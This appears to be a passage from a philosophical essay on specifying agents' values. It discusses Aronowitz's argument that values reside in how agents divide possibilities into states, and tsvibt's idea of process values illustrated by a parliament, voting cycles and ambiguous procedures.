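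The same issue affects methods that test whether something has a goal at all. MacDermott and colleagues describe a method that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, which calculates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". This method gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability, so it too needs a language in which to measure their length.

### Values in the way people divide possibilities

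Even if we could read an agent's internal language, its values might not all be in one place. Aronowitz uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from a numerical reward at each moment, to argue this about humans. Each reward arrives at a particular time, without a description of what caused it. To use it, the agent needs a state space, which divides situations into states and the agent's options into actions. The agent then learns to estimate the future reward for each action in each state.

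Masha, who has given up religious law but still asks herself "meat or dairy?", would keep one reward estimate for each kind of lunch. Suppose her estimate for dairy is 4, today's dairy lunch gives a reward of 6, and she moves her estimate halfway toward each new result. Her new estimate is 5. If the lunch was good because it was spicy, she has nowhere to record this, so tomorrow she will be more inclined to choose dairy even if it is bland.

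Aronowitz agrees that for some artificial agents, values are rewards and the state space is just a tool for getting them, as it is tempting to say of Masha. Suppose an engineer builds three robots for hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The engineer decides what to reward in each robot, then gives it the state space that leads to the best plans, after accounting for the effort of using it. The trimmer needs the heights of the hedges, the second robot needs a floor plan, and the third needs the weights of the obstacles. Someone who saw only the state spaces could guess each robot's job, but only because the engineer chose those state spaces to suit the rewards.

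Human state spaces have other sources too. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, while German often describes the whole movement with one verb. French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when the direction changed. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether people's former values also survive in this way. The suggestion that they do is based on evidence that people store such divisions in memory and that memories can be slow to change. Keeping every division up to date would take a lot of effort, so it may be reasonable for people not to try.

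The experiment supports the claim that people's divisions don't come only from their current rewards. It doesn't show that the divisions are values, since French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction than German speakers do. To argue that they are values, Aronowitz relies on what we would say about particular people.

Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. Suppose the four kinds on sale are equally common and kill the following numbers of birds a year.

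| | Visible coating | No visible coating |
|---|---|---|
| Double-pane | 1 | 9 |
| Single-pane | 2 | 10 |

Hamza asks himself "single or double?", compares averages of 6 and 5, and orders double-pane windows. The shop sends them coated or uncoated, depending on what it has. If he had asked about the coating, he would have compared 1.5 with 9.5. He knows that coatings matter but doesn't use this knowledge when he plans. Aronowitz says that if Hamza keeps planning this way, he is ambivalent about birds. The usual view is that he values them fully but plans badly.

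In the opposite case, Zaid doesn't care about birds but picks up from his brother a bird-lover's way of dividing the world. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, because caring would make his values more coherent, but isn't sure others will find this intuitive. It is hard to see why a habit he picked up from his brother should give him a reason to care. Hamza's case is more persuasive, though we could equally describe it as a failure of attention.

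The divisions matter for specifying values even if we leave this unsettled. By tsvibt's first criterion, Masha's question is part of what determines her effects, because a different question would lead to a different lunch. Changing only her rewards would leave the question in place. But her question isn't a comprehensive determiner, since it has little influence on anything besides her meals.

Aronowitz says the argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option is the same however we divide the possibilities. An agent with unlimited computing power could also compare every kind of window at once, so it wouldn't matter which question it asked first.

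### Values that name a procedure

tsvibt, in *Ah Motiva 2*, goes further than Aronowitz and argues that human values run through the whole mind. A friendship consists partly of habits of attention, such as noticing the friend in a crowd, and partly of skills and memories that involve the friend. If someone lost all of these and kept only a feeling of warmth on seeing the friend, the feeling might soon fade. Even liking blueberries depends on being able to recognize them and pick them up. A person could write down "she is a good friend" and trust the note later, which would put more of the value in one place. But the note would help only if the person could still tell who "she" was.

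Some values are easier to locate but leave open which outcomes they favor. Suppose people want a parliament to make their decisions, including decisions about things nobody has thought of yet. tsvibt calls this a process value. It specifies that a parliament should decide how large the budget should be and what should be illegal, but not what the parliament should decide, so it doesn't assign a number to each possible world.

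Once the parliament has made its decisions, we could try to infer a ranking of worlds from them. tsvibt points out that we would also have to infer a language for describing those worlds. A parliament in 1900 had no ranking of worlds that differed only in how people used gene editing, because its members had no words for the difference. To find the ranking in advance, we might have to simulate the debates in full, including those in which the members learned what gene editing was.

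A process value has to cope with new ideas to last. Suppose a new technology gives people power that the parliament doesn't understand and can't regulate. Whoever understands it can bypass the parliament and perhaps replace it. The new thing may also be a way of thinking, which is harder to recognize or ban than a weapon. tsvibt concludes that a stable process value must be able to take in new ways of thinking as well as new objects.

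Such values are still directions in one respect. If the domain consists of whole histories, we can prefer those in which a parliament sets the budget to those in which a general sets the same budget by decree. This is an ordinary utility function, much like a preference for restoring a painting over replacing it with a perfect copy. But it doesn't favor any particular budget. Even if an agent with this value robustly pushed toward parliamentary decisions, nobody could predict from that alone whether spending would rise or fall.

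The parliament's decisions may not provide the missing direction even afterward. Suppose three members rank spending on health, roads and schools as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health | Roads | Schools |
| 2 | Roads | Schools | Health |
| 3 | Schools | Health | Roads |

The parliament's members prefer health to roads, roads to schools, and schools to health, each by two votes to one. If they vote on health and roads first and then put the winner against schools, schools win. If they start with roads and schools, health wins. No ranking of the three outcomes fits all the votes. Some utility function over histories would fit if we included the order of voting in each outcome's description, but some such function fits any behavior, so this wouldn't show that the parliament was pushing toward anything.

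The procedure also needs a description, and new circumstances can make the description ambiguous. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, tsvibt observes that an agent whose values are ambiguous has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and in doing so chooses its values. Suppose that after a disputed election, two assemblies meet in different cities and each claims to be the parliament. An agent that wants the parliament to decide must choose for itself which assembly to obey, because it can't refer the question to the parliament without first settling which assembly that is.
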